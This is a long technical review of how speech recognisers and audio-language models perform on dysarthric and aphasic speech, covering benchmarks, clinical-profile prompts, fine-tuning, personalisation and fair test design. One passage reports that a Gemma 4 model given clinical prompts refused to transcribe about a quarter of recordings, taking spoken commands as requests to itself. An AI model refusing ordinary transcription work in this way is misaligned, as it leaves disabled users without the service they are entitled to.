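In the second, much larger study, Moure and colleagues (2026) tested 25 recognisers and audio-language models, including one released in March 2026, on 11,218 recordings of 437 people from the SAP collection. A clinician had rated each recording for qualities such as imprecise consonants and breathiness, from 1 (normal) to 7 (most severe). People with Parkinson's disease supplied 67% of the recordings. The rest came from people with cerebral palsy, ALS or Down syndrome, and none came from stroke survivors.

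Qwen3-ASR, a small dedicated recogniser from Alibaba, had the lowest WER, at 13.4%. The next four were Qwen3-Omni (13.8%), Voxtral Small (13.9%), Whisper large-v3 (14.4%) and Cohere Transcribe (14.5%), which are probably too close together to rank with confidence. Size didn't help much, as the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3-ASR beat several audio-language models many times larger, including a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 with a WER of 41.2%.

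A model that does much better on typical speech may do only slightly better on dysarthric speech. In The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark*, Voxtral Small had a WER of 3.0% and Whisper large-v3 had 4.2%, so Voxtral made almost 30% fewer errors. On the SAP recordings, it made only about 4% fewer. This compares just two models on two very different tests, but it is a reason not to choose a system for disabled users from a general ranking.

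Error rates varied much more by condition than among the leading systems. Qwen3-ASR's WER was 7.3% for people with Parkinson's disease, 17.6% for ALS, 22.7% for Down syndrome and 33.3% for cerebral palsy. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern in November 2026 when they tested Whisper large-v3 on 41 SAP speakers. Its CER was 8.0% for Parkinson's disease, 11.6% for ALS, 15.1% for Down syndrome and 19.6% for cerebral palsy. For four speakers who had had a stroke, the CER was 20.8%, but the uncertainty range was 7% to 42%.

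### Telling the model about the speaker's condition

A speech therapist listens differently when they know that a client has cerebral palsy. Audio-language models accept text along with sound, so in principle they could also use this information without retraining. Moure and colleagues tested whether ten models do so.

Every model transcribed the same recordings several times, each time with a different prompt. The baseline prompt only asked for a transcript. A second prompt gave the diagnosis and a short description of how it tends to affect speech. A third added the clinician's ratings, such as "Imprecise consonants: 4/7". Other versions shortened the ratings or added the transcript from an earlier attempt.

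None of the ten models improved meaningfully when given clinical details. For four of them, the full clinical profile changed word error rate (WER) by less than one percentage point. Audio Flamingo 3 needed an instruction to transcribe reliably, and its WER stayed at about 16% whatever clinical details followed that instruction. The other five got worse. Voxtral Small went from 13.9% to 18.9%, and a version of Gemma 4 that reasons in writing before it answers went from 30.2% to 50.4%, largely because it left out much of what the speaker had said.

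With the clinical prompt, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 refused to transcribe about 24% of the recordings, up from 2.4%. Among recordings of commands to a digital assistant, it refused 52%. It treated the speaker's words as a request to itself and declined to carry them out instead of transcribing them, a failure that would matter in a real assistant.

To find out why the extra text hurt performance, the researchers ran three controls on Voxtral Small and the smallest Gemma 4 model. One replaced the clinical profile with that of a speaker who had a different condition. The other two used unrelated text and additional transcription instructions, each of the same length as the profile.

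| Added to the prompt | Voxtral Small WER | Gemma 4 (smallest) WER |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.9% | 30.2% |
| The speaker's own clinical profile | 18.9% | 37.2% |
| A profile from a speaker with another condition | 19.0% | 38.3% |
| Unrelated text | 17.0% | 36.1% |
| More transcription instructions | 15.3% | 30.2% |

If the models had used the clinical information, they should have done clearly better with the correct profile than with the wrong one. Voxtral Small did practically the same with both, and Gemma's results differed by about one point. Unrelated text caused most of the same harm, so the models were reacting mainly to the presence of extra text, not its content. Length alone wasn't the cause, because additional instructions did little or no harm.

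The controls covered only two models, both of which got worse with extra text, so they don't show how the four steadier models handled the profile. It is also unclear how much even an ideal system could gain from one. A rating of 4 out of 7 for imprecise consonants doesn't show which consonants a speaker blurs, and a few recordings of the person's voice would probably be more useful. On this evidence, telling an off-the-shelf model the speaker's diagnosis doesn't improve its accuracy.

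### What changed after fine-tuning

Moure and colleagues then trained Voxtral Small further on the SAP recordings. They split the 437 speakers into five groups and tested on each group after training on the other four. WER fell from 13.9% to 6.7%. The smallest Gemma model improved too, from 30.2% to 20.4%. The researchers take this to mean that the models' main weakness is a lack of dysarthric speech in their training data, which seems right.

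Training had less effect on the most impaired speech. Voxtral's error after training was 3.1% on recordings rated mild, 13.1% on moderate ones and 61.6% on severe ones, although the severe group had only 21 recordings.

They also trained a version of each model on recordings with and without clinical profiles. After this training, the extra text no longer did harm, but the profile still gave almost no benefit on average. Voxtral scored 6.6% with the profile and 6.7% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Right and wrong profiles again gave equivalent results for Voxtral, while the small Gemma model did less than half a point better with the right one.

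The difference was larger on difficult recordings than on average. On recordings where the model trained on audio alone got more than 40% of the words wrong, the version that also received the profile had a lower WER, by 11.7 points for Voxtral and 9.2 points for Gemma. On easy recordings, the profile made results slightly worse. Using it only on the hard ones would reduce Voxtral's overall WER from 6.65% to 5.99% and Gemma's from 20.4% to 18.3%.

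At least part of this gain probably comes from how the researchers chose the hard recordings. If two equally good systems each got a different tenth of the sentences wrong at random, the second would look far better on the sentences the first got wrong and slightly worse on the rest, which is also the pattern in the study. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this problem by grouping speakers according to Whisper's errors and then measuring a different recogniser. Doing the same here, and comparing the profile-trained model with and without the profile, would show how much of the gain is real.

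The gain would also be difficult to achieve in practice. The researchers identified the hard recordings by checking transcripts against the correct text, which a live system doesn't have. They tried several substitutes, including the clinician's ratings and disagreement between systems, but none recovered the gain.

Other work suggests that a suitably trained language model can help with unclear speech. Aboeitta, Sharshar and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging ASR and LLMs for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, trained systems on dysarthric speech and tested them on TORGO. Whisper had a WER of 38%, and a version that replaced its text-producing half with the language model Vicuna had 21%. But when they trained the combined system on TORGO and tested it on another collection, its WER was 87%.

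### Why one study reports 13% and the other over 51%

Much of the gap between the two headline results arises because the 13.4% is an average over all the SAP recordings, whereas the 51% and above covers only TORGO's speakers with severe dysarthria. Whisper large-v3 was tested in both studies, so its scores allow a fairer comparison. Its overall WER is 14.4% on SAP and about 27% on TORGO when its three TORGO scores are weighted by the number of recordings.

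The mix of conditions can account for the rest. TORGO has no speakers with Parkinson's disease, who make up two-thirds of the SAP recordings and whose speech is easier to recognise. When the SAP results are limited to cerebral palsy and ALS, the two conditions in TORGO, Whisper's WER is also about 27%. The match is partly luck, because the two sets differ in their sentences and in the proportions of each condition, but it shows that the studies don't really disagree about how well Whisper works.

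Dysarthria is also milder overall in SAP than in TORGO. About 86% of the SAP recordings have an average clinical rating near 1 or 2, and only 152 of the 11,218 are near 4 or above. In TORGO, 39% of the recordings come from speakers labelled severe. Whisper's WER was 48.3% on SAP recordings at level 4, close to its 52.9% on TORGO's severe group.

Recording quality probably doesn't explain why TORGO's scores are worse than SAP's. TORGO's speakers wore headset microphones in a controlled setting, which should make recognition easier. Many SAP recordings are spontaneous answers, and over a thousand last more than 30 seconds.

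### What "severe" means

Researchers use "severity" for at least three different measurements. In SAP, it is a clinician's rating of the speech. In TORGO, it is a label supplied with the collection and not based on a standard clinical test. Nguyen and colleagues grouped speakers by severity according to how many errors Whisper made transcribing their speech.

Clinical ratings predict recognition errors only loosely. In the SAP study, a recording's average rating had a correlation of 0.42 with Qwen3-ASR's WER, and its intelligibility rating alone had a correlation of 0.49. One reason is that the average includes qualities such as a monotone or breathy voice, which may be obvious to a clinician but cause few recognition errors. Raters also disagree. When López and colleagues had linguistics graduates rate the same 50 recordings for intelligibility on a five-point scale, agreement was only fair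 (0.38 after correcting for chance), although most ratings were within one point of each other.

Grouping speakers by a recogniser's own errors reflects users' experience more directly. Nguyen and colleagues tested Parakeet, a public NVIDIA recogniser, on sentences that were not in the study's training data. Its CER was 2.4% for the speakers Whisper transcribed most accurately and 51.9% for those Whisper transcribed least accurately. But a speaker's severity group can change with the recogniser even if their speech doesn't. An evaluator can't compare "severe" results from two studies without checking how each defined the word.

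### Scores for newer systems

Commercial systems have changed since September 2025, but public tests on dysarthric speech have lagged behind. In January 2026, López and colleagues tested ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 on Spanish speech from online videos of 22 people with ALS, Parkinson's disease or the effects of a stroke. It had a WER of 20.7%, compared with 36.4% for Whisper large-v3. The Decoder reported a WER of 2.3% for Scribe v2 on typical speech, though in a different test.

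Much of Whisper's disadvantage came from repeated text, which counted in full because the scores had no cap at 100%. When the researchers deleted back-to-back repetitions of words and phrases from Whisper's transcripts, its WER fell to 22.0%, close to Scribe's. This clean-up might also remove repetitions that the speaker really made, which would be a problem for anyone who needs a verbatim transcript.

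The best system can also depend on the condition. *Huntington Disease Automatic Speech Recognition with Biomarker Supervision* (2026) reported a WER of 7.0% for a Parakeet model and 18.4% for Whisper large-v2 on speech from people with Huntington's disease, an inherited condition that causes involuntary movements. On the SAP recordings, Parakeet did slightly worse than the newer Whisper large-v3 (15.9% against 14.4%).

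Tests of the latest services use other kinds of speech. *Beyond Word Error Rate*, from November 2026, includes OpenAI's GPT-Live and found that it handled whispering well, with a WER of 8.8% against 7.3% on quiet, ordinary English. Zoom's recogniser scored 7.4% on ordinary English but 34.7% on whispers. Again, two systems with similar scores on typical speech differed greatly on an unusual voice. GPT-Live's result on whispers doesn't predict how it would do on dysarthric speech, because people who whisper still form their consonants precisely.

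Appen's *Medical Speech-to-Text Benchmark* tests Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, OpenAI's gpt-transcribe and Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe 2 only on dictation by doctors. None of these systems appears to have a published score on dysarthric speech. Repeating Alsayegh and Masood's test on them would be fairly easy, since TORGO is public and the benchmarking code is open. However, a developer may have trained its system on TORGO, in which case the system would score better on TORGO than on speech from a new speaker.

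## Recognisers adapted to dysarthric speech, and what makes a test of them fair

Developers can adapt a recogniser to dysarthric speech with recordings of many people, as Moure and colleagues did, or personalise it with speech from the one person who will use it. Both can greatly improve accuracy, but the measured improvement depends heavily on the test. In one study, a system made two and a half times as many errors on new sentences as on sentences from its training data.

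### The 2025 and 2026 challenges

The first SAP challenge, in 2025, used about 415 hours of speech from 524 people. Zheng and colleagues gave teams the recordings of 369 people for training and 55 for development, and kept back two test sets of 50 people each. Nobody appeared in more than one set, so the test was speaker-independent.

Twenty-two teams submitted systems, and 12 beat the baseline, an off-the-shelf version of Whisper. The winning system cut WER on the final test set from Whisper's 17.82% to 8.11%, and the runner-up reached 10.03%. The leading teams all trained a public recogniser, either Whisper or NVIDIA's Parakeet, on the SAP speech, then refined it in quite different ways. The winner averaged several saved versions of its model, for example, while another team corrected transcripts with a language model. The top five still finished within four percentage points of each other,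 so most of the gain probably came from the training speech.

The 8.11% mainly reflects speech from people with Parkinson's disease, who supplied 73.4% of the training speech and 75.9% of the test speech. The final test set had so few people with Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or stroke that the organisers gave no separate results for them. The top five systems had an average error rate of 7.36% for people with ALS and 10.06% for people with Parkinson's disease. The winning system's error rate averaged 9.61% across speakers with Parkinson's disease, with a standard deviation of 14 points, so a few of them must have had error rates several times the average.

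The second challenge, in 2026, has a larger collection and a better balance of conditions. Its two hidden test sets together contain 66 people with ALS, 58 with cerebral palsy, 32 with Down syndrome, 24 who have had a stroke and only 13 with Parkinson's disease. Results from the two years are hard to compare because the 2026 test has far more speakers with the conditions that recognisers handle worst. One strong 2026 entry had a WER of 11.69% on the first hidden set, compared with 8.11% for the 2025 winner, but the baseline WER was also higher in 2026, at 21.53%.

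The 2026 challenge also added a streaming track, for systems that transcribe while the person is still talking. The Speech Accessibility Project measures the delay before the first words appear and the delay between the end of the recording and the final text, then averages the two medians. A system wins a share of the $10,000 prize if no other system beats it on both speed and accuracy. The score doesn't show whether a system would cut a live speaker off at a pause, because the organisers know exactly when each recording ends and measure the final delay from that point.

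In August, the Speech Accessibility Project (2026) announced that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had selected the challenge as one of 16 for its 2026 competition track. The final results are not yet public. The prizes depend on the second hidden test set, and the organisers had not released those scores when Nguyen and colleagues wrote up their entry in November. The available scores are for the first set, Test1. Teams could submit to it more than once and see results within days, so the best Test1 scores may slightly overstate how well the systems perform.

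### Who gained from adaptation

Nguyen and colleagues trained Parakeet on about 950 hours of SAP speech from more than 1,100 people. Their best entry had a CER of 7.81% on Test1, roughly half the baseline's 15.26%. Their streaming entries were only slightly less accurate, with CERs of 7.96–8.07% on ordinary processors, and the later ones had a combined median delay of about 0.9 seconds.

The researchers used 41 people from the development data to see who benefited. The table gives CER before and after training, with the range from resampling speakers in brackets.

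| Condition | Speakers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 11 | 7.5% (3.2–13.3) | 4.8% (2.4–7.5) |
| ALS | 10 | 8.6% (3.8–19.4) | 5.0% (2.0–11.7) |
| Cerebral palsy | 9 | 20.4% (10.1–40.1) | 8.5% (5.0–14.3) |
| Down syndrome | 7 | 14.7% (10.1–19.7) | 7.0% (5.0–9.7) |
| Stroke | 4 | 20.6% (7.4–50.7) | 8.6% (3.0–17.2) |
| All | 41 | 12.2% (8.4–16.8) | 6.1% (4.5–8.0) |

Cerebral palsy and stroke had the worst results before training and improved most, though they remained the hardest conditions.

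The researchers made the same comparison for their 124 new speakers, grouped by Whisper's errors. This analysis used a simpler version of their system and only sentences that were not in its training data.

| Whisper's CER for the speaker | Speakers | Before | After | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
| 5–15% | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 15–30% | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
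| 30% or more | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

Training helped the hardest group most, but the system still got almost one in three of their characters wrong. That is probably too many for dictation, although nobody has tested whether these speakers would find the system useful.

### Sentences from the training data

SAP asks many people to say the same things, so a test recording from a new speaker may contain a sentence that other people said in the training data. Nguyen and colleagues measured how much this matters by holding back some recordings of 300 people from the training set and comparing character error rates (CERs) after training across four cases.

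| | Sentence in training data | New sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker in training data | 1.45% | 5.02% |
| New speaker | 2.58% | 6.42% |

Including a test sentence in the training data cut errors for new speakers by 60%, while including a speaker cut errors on new sentences by only about 22%. The 22% may be an overestimate, because those speakers' test recordings came from the same sessions as their training recordings.

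Before training, Parakeet made more errors on the repeated sentences than on the new ones (16.18% against 9.89% for new speakers), so the repeated sentences weren't simply easier. Many of them were short commands, which give a recogniser little context. When the researchers compared recordings of similar length, the gap narrowed to 4.89% against 8.32%, so length explains part of it. The rest probably comes from what the model learned about the sentences themselves. If the training data contains "turn on the kitchen lights" hundreds of times, the model can recognise a blurred recording of it if it sounds more like that sentence than any other.

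Testing on sentences used in training can badly distort the results for the speakers who matter most. For the speakers who were hardest to recognise, the character error rate (CER) after training was 16.4% over all recordings, most of which repeated training sentences, but 30.6% on new sentences.

The 2025 organisers dropped every test recording whose text also appeared in the training data, which cut the final test set by 55%, from 17,752 recordings to 8,043. *Towards Robust Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026), which describes a dataset for testing whether language models can correct recognition errors, applies the same rule to SAP recordings. It also keeps only utterances of 4 to 32 words, which excludes short ones such as "stop" and "lights off".

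Scores on familiar sentences are still useful to someone who controls their home with, say, thirty fixed commands, which they could record in advance. When a person had already said a sentence in the training data, the character error rate (CER) on another recording of it was only 0.75%. An evaluator can reasonably report that number for a command system, as long as it isn't presented as the system's accuracy on anything the person might say.

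A fair test of an adapted recogniser on open-ended speech needs speakers and sentences that were not in its training data. A personalised recogniser has to be trained on speech from the person it will be tested on, so its test needs new sentences from a different recording session. In either case, the developers should not have used the test recordings to choose between versions of the system.

### How many speakers a test needs

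The four stroke survivors in Nguyen's panel supplied 508 recordings, but the range for their average error rate before training still ran from 7.4% to 50.7%. When four people are redrawn from the panel at random, with replacement, each has about a one in three chance of being left out. The average falls sharply if the speaker who is hardest to recognise is left out, and rises sharply if that speaker is drawn twice. More recordings of the same four people would hardly narrow the range.

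Small panels also tend to miss the speakers who are hardest to recognise. If a system fails badly for one user in ten, a panel of ten people has a 35% chance of including none of those users, and a panel of four has a 66% chance. A panel without them would make the system's average error rate look too low.

Even with 50 speakers, scores depend a lot on chance. In 2025, the organisers picked the two hidden test sets in the same way, yet the same version of Whisper had a WER of 14.97% on one and 17.82% on the other. That difference of 2.85 points is larger than the 1.9 points between the winner and the runner-up. The ranking is more trustworthy than the absolute scores because every team's system was tested on the same 50 people.

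For the same reason, overlapping ranges don't necessarily mean two systems perform equally well. In the table of conditions, the ranges before and after training overlap for Parkinson's disease, ALS and stroke. Most of that spread comes from differences between people, and both systems transcribed the same people. To find out whether training helped, an evaluator should calculate the difference between the systems in each random redraw, then report a range for that difference.

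Choosing a system on a small panel adds another bias. Nguyen and colleagues used their 41 speakers to decide which changes to keep. The chosen system had a CER of 6.09% on the panel and 7.87% on Test1. Adjusting the panel to match the hidden sets' mix of conditions raises the panel CER to 6.79%, which explains about two fifths of the gap. The researchers attribute some of the rest to the panel having few of the hardest speakers. Some may also come from choosing changes that happened to suit those 41 people.

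They found it useful to set pass or fail rules on separate speakers before looking at the results, and to check the speakers who were hardest to recognise separately. Several changes that made no difference overall made results worse for people who spoke slowly or had severe impairments.

### Three definitions of severity

Checking the speakers who are hardest to recognise separately requires a way to decide who they are, and clinicians' ratings, the labels in a speech collection and a recogniser's own errors can put the same person in different groups.

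In *CANDOR*, Muller, Roberts and colleagues (2026) brought together 61 collections of typical and dysarthric speech in 17 languages. They conclude that almost every paper defines severity differently. Fifteen of the collections have severity labels, but there is no validated way to convert one collection's labels into another's, so a "severe" group in Italian may have little in common with one in Mandarin.

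A diagnosis is an even weaker guide to whether someone's speech is impaired. The VOC-ALS collection includes 102 people with ALS, 21 of whom had no measurable speech impairment. Counting all 102 as dysarthric would make a recogniser look better on dysarthric speech than it is.

Clinical ratings describe the speech itself, but how severe it appears depends on which rating is used. *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (2026) shows that SAP's intelligibility ratings cluster at level 1, the mildest, while its naturalness ratings are much more evenly spread. The same recordings would therefore contain few severe cases by intelligibility and many by naturalness.

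Ratings can also miss what makes speech hard for a machine to recognise. Raja, Ganesan and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition*, list identical clinical scores for two of the eight TORGO speakers with dysarthria. The scores match in all eight categories, including a normal score for intelligibility. Yet after personalisation, the recogniser got 30.8% of one speaker's words wrong and 9.9% of the other's. The match might be a copying error in the clinical data, but an evaluator relying on the scores would have put both people in the same group.

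Grouping speakers by a recogniser's errors avoids this problem but makes severity depend on the test. When Nguyen and colleagues used all recordings instead of only new sentences, the easiest group grew from 37 to 41 people, although the speakers and the recogniser were the same.

The best approach is probably to group people by the errors that a recogniser outside the comparison makes on their speech, as Nguyen and colleagues did, and to publish their clinical ratings too. The grouping shows whether a new system helps the people whom existing ones fail, and the ratings let a clinician or later researcher judge who those people are.

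### Training on one person's voice

Personalisation can make a recogniser useful to someone for whom off-the-shelf systems barely work. Huber, Kernahan and Waibel (2026), in *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech*, worked with a German speaker whose dysarthria came from a viral brain disease. The speaker read fairy tales aloud at home for 92 hours in total. The team then put a personalised version of Whisper into a phone app, which the speaker used in daily life and whose mistakes they could correct. Recordings with corrected transcripts formed a second test set. The table gives WER for different amounts of training speech.

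| Training speech from the user | Reading aloud | Everyday use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 128.4% | 109.7% |
| 1.4 hours | 15.8% | 38.0% |
| 22.5 hours | 10.7% | 16.1% |
| All the reading (about 90 hours) | – | 7.8% |
| Reading plus corrections (98.6 hours) | 9.7% | – |

The first 1.4 hours of recordings brought most of the improvement on reading, and the last 76 hours lowered the error rate by only one more point. The extra recordings helped much more in everyday use. A developer who tested only on reading might have stopped at 1.4 hours, when the system still got more than a third of everyday words wrong.

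The 7.8% may be flattering because the speaker corrected the app's own drafts, so any small errors the speaker overlooked would stay in the reference and count as correct. This would particularly favour the model that wrote the drafts and any closely related model.

*DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (Condado and Lobo, 2026) describes how Paulo Condado, a Portuguese researcher with cerebral palsy, personalised Whisper for himself with much less speech. He recorded 765 samples, lasting 3 hours and 22 minutes in total, between late August and early September 2026. To test the result, Fernando Lobo, who had not seen the sentences in those samples, wrote 100 new ones, and Condado recorded them on a different day. Personalisation reduced the word error rate on the new sentences from 30.4% to 12.4%, and the character error rate from 15.6% to 5.4%.

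Condado trained the model on a desktop computer and built an app that repeats what he says in a synthetic voice, with an average delay of 1.85 seconds. He uses it for tasks such as ordering coffee. The test was well designed, but it used only sentences read aloud. He reports that the system works about as well in conversation, but has not yet measured this.

More recordings don't guarantee accurate recognition. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* describes a Czech teenager with severe dysarthria who breathes through an opening in the windpipe. The team trained a small version of Whisper on about 27 hours of the teenager's speech. CER fell from 94% to 43% on scripted conversations, but was still 64% in a spontaneous one. The model had to be small enough to respond almost live, which may have reduced its accuracy, but the teenager's speech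 was also much harder to recognise than Condado's. Off-the-shelf Whisper recognised none of the teenager's words, whereas Condado's off-the-shelf WER was 30%.

A recogniser can learn partly from other people with dysarthria. Raja and colleagues compared four versions of a small Whisper model on the eight TORGO speakers, keeping all test sentences out of the training data. The average WER was 70.9% without further training and 49.3% after training on the other speakers with dysarthria, with no recordings from the person being tested. Adding 128 recordings from that person reduced it to 36.4%, about the same as personalising the original model with 256 recordings (37.0%). Starting from other people's dysarthric speech therefore roughly halved the amount each user had to record.

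Starting from the model trained on other people gave slightly worse results for one of the mildest speakers and made no difference for another. The paper's best figure, 32.6%, comes from taking the best of several runs for each person. The average over those runs was 36.5%, no better than personalising from the start with all of the person's recordings.

The people in these studies may not be typical users. Condado is a researcher who can program, and the German speaker was willing to read aloud for 92 hours. Their results don't show how well an adapted recogniser would work for people who tire after ten minutes or who gave up on the recordings.

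### Human listeners as a yardstick

A WER of 25% might mean that the system is poor, or that the speech is so unclear that nobody could do better. Asking people to transcribe the same recordings helps to tell which, though their accuracy depends greatly on who is listening.

When Condado took one of Lobo's courses more than 25 years ago, Lobo could not understand his questions, and a classmate who knew his voice had to interpret. Now that Lobo is familiar with Condado's speech, he understands him almost perfectly. This gave Condado and Lobo reason to expect that a machine could learn the patterns too.

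The Czech team tested both kinds of listener on 25 short recordings of one to three words. Eight people who didn't know the teenager had an average CER of 118%, so they were essentially guessing. Four of the teenager's assistants averaged 71%, and the personalised recogniser had 57%. The best of the four assistants did better than the recogniser, with 42%, but was also one of the researchers, had prepared the recordings and knew what sort of sentences to expect.

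The system therefore beat most of the familiar listeners, but the test gave them little of what they normally rely on. In daily life, the assistants can see the teenager's lips, know what is going on and ask again. The test would be a good way to choose between a recogniser and a person who has only the audio, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the app would improve on having an assistant in the room.

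*Comparing Human and Automatic Recognition of Dutch Dysarthric Continuous Speech* (Zhang, de Groot and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for one speaker whose severe dysarthria made both reading and spontaneous speech hard to follow. Human listeners and three off-the-shelf systems, including Whisper and Google's Chirp 3, all got more than 70% of words wrong on average. Personalised systems made fewer errors than the listeners but still got more than 23% of words wrong. Outperforming listeners who miss most of the words is a low standard, and the researchers describe the systems only as getting closer to being useful.

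Unfamiliar listeners are still the right comparison for some purposes. They show how well strangers understand the user without any technology, which is the situation Condado's app is meant to improve. Familiar listeners show how much information the voice still carries. If a relative can understand a recording without seeing the speaker, better training might let a recogniser do so too. A useful test would include both groups, give them the same audio as the system, and report what else they knew.

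Another check is to record the same words in a typical voice. The Czech team did this with its scripted conversations, and a version of the small Whisper model trained on standard Czech had a CER of 19.7% on the new recordings. The teenager's 43.3% therefore includes some errors that the model would also have made on typical speech.

### Out-of-the-box or personalised scores

Developers could report how well a system works for a new user immediately, or after it has adapted to that user's voice. Either figure alone can mislead.

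The out-of-the-box score describes what most people with dysarthria experience when they call a bank's voice agent or use a shared smart speaker, because such systems can rarely adapt to one person's voice. Recording speech for adaptation is also hard work for the people who need it most. Huber and colleagues report that their speaker needed long breaks and could only have managed the recordings at home. The Czech teenager called the standard reading sessions "a drag" and described a feeling of futility, so the team replaced most of them with scripted dialogues on topics the teenager liked.

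Personalisation may not last either. Raja and colleagues point out that a person's speech can change over time and no longer match a personalised model. This is a particular concern in ALS, where someone might have to make new recordings every few months as speaking becomes harder. None of the personalisation results above include a planned retest months later.

On the other hand, an out-of-the-box score can make useful technology look hopeless. The German speaker's score was 128.4%, yet the personalised app became part of their daily life and gave them confidence to talk more. Out-of-the-box scores also stop distinguishing between systems once nearly every word is wrong, even though two recognisers with error rates near 100% might respond very differently to an hour of training.

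Which score deserves more weight depends on the product. For a public telephone service, the out-of-the-box score matters more, because a caller can't be expected to record anything first. For a personal communication aid that someone will use all day, a few hours of recording may be reasonable to ask for, and the personalised score is more informative.

An even better report would give a curve like the German one, starting with no speech from the user and adding more in steps. The starting point should include a system adapted to other people with dysarthria, since that requires no recordings from the new user. The report should also give the time people spent recording, including breaks, and count those who stopped early. Leaving them out would make personalisation seem to work for everyone when it had only worked for those who could finish.

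## Transcribing speakers with aphasia or dementia

Adapting a recogniser to dysarthria means training it to match distorted sounds to words. In aphasia, the sounds may be clear but the word wrong. A speaker may say "chair" for "lamp" (a paraphasia), use a word that doesn't exist (a neologism), abandon a sentence halfway or stop for several seconds in the middle of a phrase.

The reference transcript is much harder to settle for speakers with aphasia or dementia than for speakers with dysarthria. When a speaker with aphasia tells a story, the sounds, the words and the intended message can all differ from one another, and sometimes nobody, including the speaker, can say what the intended word was.

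### One wrong word, three outputs

Suppose a man wants to turn on a lamp by voice and says "turn on the um the l- the chair". The table gives the WER of three possible outputs against three references: everything he said, his words without the hesitations ("turn on the chair") and what he meant ("turn on the lamp").

| Output | Everything he said | Tidied words | What he meant |
|---|---|---|---|
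| turn on the um the l- the chair | 0% | 100% | 125% |
| turn on the chair | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| turn on the heater | 62.5% | 25% | 25% |

The verbatim output suits clinical assessment. It shows that he hesitated, produced the first sound of the right word and then named another piece of furniture. These details help a therapist work out where his word-finding breaks down. The tidied output suits captions because it is quick to read and viewers can often see what he is looking at.

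For a command, the tidied output is safe but not very helpful. "Turn on the chair" makes no sense, so a sensible assistant would ask what he wants. The verbatim output might work better if a language model handles the request, since the "l-" and a list of his devices are enough to suggest the lamp. "Turn on the heater" suits none of these uses. An assistant would carry it out, yet its WER against what he meant is 25%, the same as for the harmless "turn on the chair".

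People with aphasia seem to want tidied transcripts for everyday use. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, showed six of them several versions of a sentence, and all six chose the most heavily tidied one as closest to what they meant to say. Some people earlier in recovery also thought fuller transcripts could be useful as a record of their progress.

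### Benchmarks on AphasiaBank

Most tests of recognisers on aphasic speech use AphasiaBank, a shared archive of recordings and transcripts started in 2007. Participants typically retell the story of Cinderella, describe a series of pictures and explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Transcribers mark fillers, word fragments, repetitions, self-corrections and unintelligible speech with fixed codes.

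*Task-Dependent Linguistic Measures in Aphasia Discourse* (Al Kubaisi, 2026) compared the three tasks in the same 61 people. The Cinderella task drew the most words and, among the 31 people who said enough in every task, the most fillers and repetitions per word. A benchmark made up mostly of Cinderella stories is therefore probably harder for a recogniser than one made up of sandwich recipes, though the study did not test speech recognition.

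In the largest recent comparison, Mei and colleagues ran six commercial services on 4,342 segments from 321 people with aphasia and 1,843 segments from 216 people without it. They tidied the outputs and reference transcripts in the way the six participants preferred. The services got 12–17% of words wrong for people with aphasia and 6–9% for people without it. Averaged over the services, the error rate was much higher for some types of aphasia than others.

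| Group | People | Average WER |
|---|---|---|
| No aphasia | 216 | 7% |
| Anomic (mainly trouble finding words) | 98 | 11.7% |
| Conduction (fluent, but trouble repeating words) | 32 | 15.9% |
| Wernicke's | 19 | 17.8% |
| Broca's | 89 | 21.5% |
| Global (severe trouble speaking and understanding) | 12 | 30.5% |

The best service also depended on the type of aphasia. Whisper ranked third of six for anomic aphasia and last for global aphasia. The WER of 17.8% for Wernicke's aphasia doesn't mean that a reader could recover more than 80% of the message, because a recogniser can accurately transcribe fluent speech that carries little meaning.

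These figures are probably too low, because the researchers removed every segment that contained an unintelligible word or an invented word with no ordinary spelling. They kept invented words they could spell, such as "wizardess". They also removed segments shorter than four words, so one-word answers are missing.

Settings also affect accuracy. Microsoft's default mode stopped transcribing at long silences and had a WER of 79%, while Google's default model often returned nothing and had a WER of 57%. The researchers switched both services to better options before the main comparison, so a customer who kept the defaults would have had a much higher error rate than the published 12–17%.

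Mei and colleagues also compared segments matched for word count and for the speaker's age, education and other traits, and the gap between people with and without aphasia shrank to between one and five points. But saying few words is often part of aphasia, so matching on word count removes many of the people the audit was about. The share of segments from people with Broca's aphasia fell from 24% to 18%, while the share from people with anomic aphasia, the mildest group, rose from 33% to 41%. The unmatched figures are therefore a better guide to what users with aphasia experience. However, all the transcripts date from October 2023, and Google has since replaced its model twice.

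Kollapally and Akers (2025), in *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Aphasia*, further trained four public speech recognisers on aphasic speech. Whisper had the lowest median word error rate, at about 21%, and two others had 27–30%. The test audio lasted only 21 minutes and came from a single collection of older recordings, whose speakers included people with dementia and dysarthria. The reference transcripts also included the interviewer, so the 21% partly measures how well Whisper transcribed a clinician's fluent questions.

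Their analysis of verbs is more informative. All four systems' transcripts contained too few verbs relative to nouns, with Whisper closest to the reference. A transcript that keeps "boy", "ball" and "window" but loses "kicked" and "broke" names the people and things in the story but not what happened. Missing verbs could also mislead a clinician, because a shortage of verbs can be a symptom of aphasia. Two experts in speech-language pathology rated the clinical usability of about 100 utterances per system from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). They gave Whisper a 3 and the other systems 4 or 4.5.

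*AS-ASR* (Bao, Huo et al., 2025) trained the smallest version of Whisper, which can run on a cheap portable device, on a mixture of AphasiaBank recordings and TED talks. WER on aphasic speech fell from 75.5% to 45.4%, and stayed at about 12% on the talks. Despite this large gain, the system still made almost one error for every two words of aphasic speech.

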